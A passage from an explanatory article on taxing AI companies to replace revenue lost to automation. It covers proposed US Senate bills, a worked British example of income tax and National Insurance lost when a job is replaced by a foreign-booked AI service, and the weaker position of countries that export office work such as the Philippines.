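Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has proposed the most drastic measure, a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares that would go into a public fund, as PYMNTS reports in *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). The shares would give the public a claim on profits without anyone having to count tokens. At first, though, they would pay for only a small part of social protection. A $1 trillion fund paying out 4 per cent a year would provide $40 billion, while federal payroll taxes raise roughly $1.7 trillion.

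Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona would use taxes on technology companies' profits to pay for an "AI Horizon Fund" for workers (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*, 2026). If AI caused mass unemployment, another bill would tax AI tokens to pay for work in construction, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Waiting for mass unemployment would spare AI companies the tax while jobs were plentiful, but it would leave the government with no reserve when the layoffs began.

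All these bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Faivre and Cen note that tax bills can pass the Senate by a simple majority under a procedure called budget reconciliation. An AI tax therefore has an easier route than most of the worker-protection bills, though President Trump could still veto it.

### When the profits are booked abroad

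Countries normally tax a company's profits where it books them, which may be far from where its customers work. Suppose a British manufacturer replaces an employee on £50,000 with an AI service that costs £40,000 a year, from a provider that books all its profit abroad. Britain loses about £17,230 in income tax and National Insurance. The manufacturer saves £16,750, including £6,750 in employer National Insurance, and if it keeps this as profit, it pays £4,190 more corporation tax. It reclaims any VAT on the service, so Britain gains no revenue from that. Overall, Britain loses about three quarters of the revenue it collected from the job.

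A levy on AI revenue would recover part of the loss, because it is charged according to where the customer is. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* finds that it would raise the same amount whether the servers were in London or Oregon. At 3 per cent, though, Britain would collect only £1,200 on this service. A much higher rate would fall partly on British firms through higher prices and could provoke the country where the AI companies are based. Canada dropped its digital services tax in 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

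International agreements have so far offered limited help. The global minimum tax that more than 130 countries endorsed in 2021 is meant to make large companies pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits, but the money goes mainly to the countries where they book profits or have their headquarters. A companion plan would have let countries tax part of the largest companies' profits from local customers, but governments have not put it into effect.

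Countries that export office work are in a worse position than Britain. If an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with AI, the Philippines loses the wages and the tax on them. The bank may buy the AI service from another American company, in which case the Philippines has no sale, profit or customer to tax. A Philippine consumption tax would not help much, because the people who lost their jobs would have less to spend. Only a transfer from the countries that collect the tax would replace the money, and none of the American bills described above is designed to provide one.
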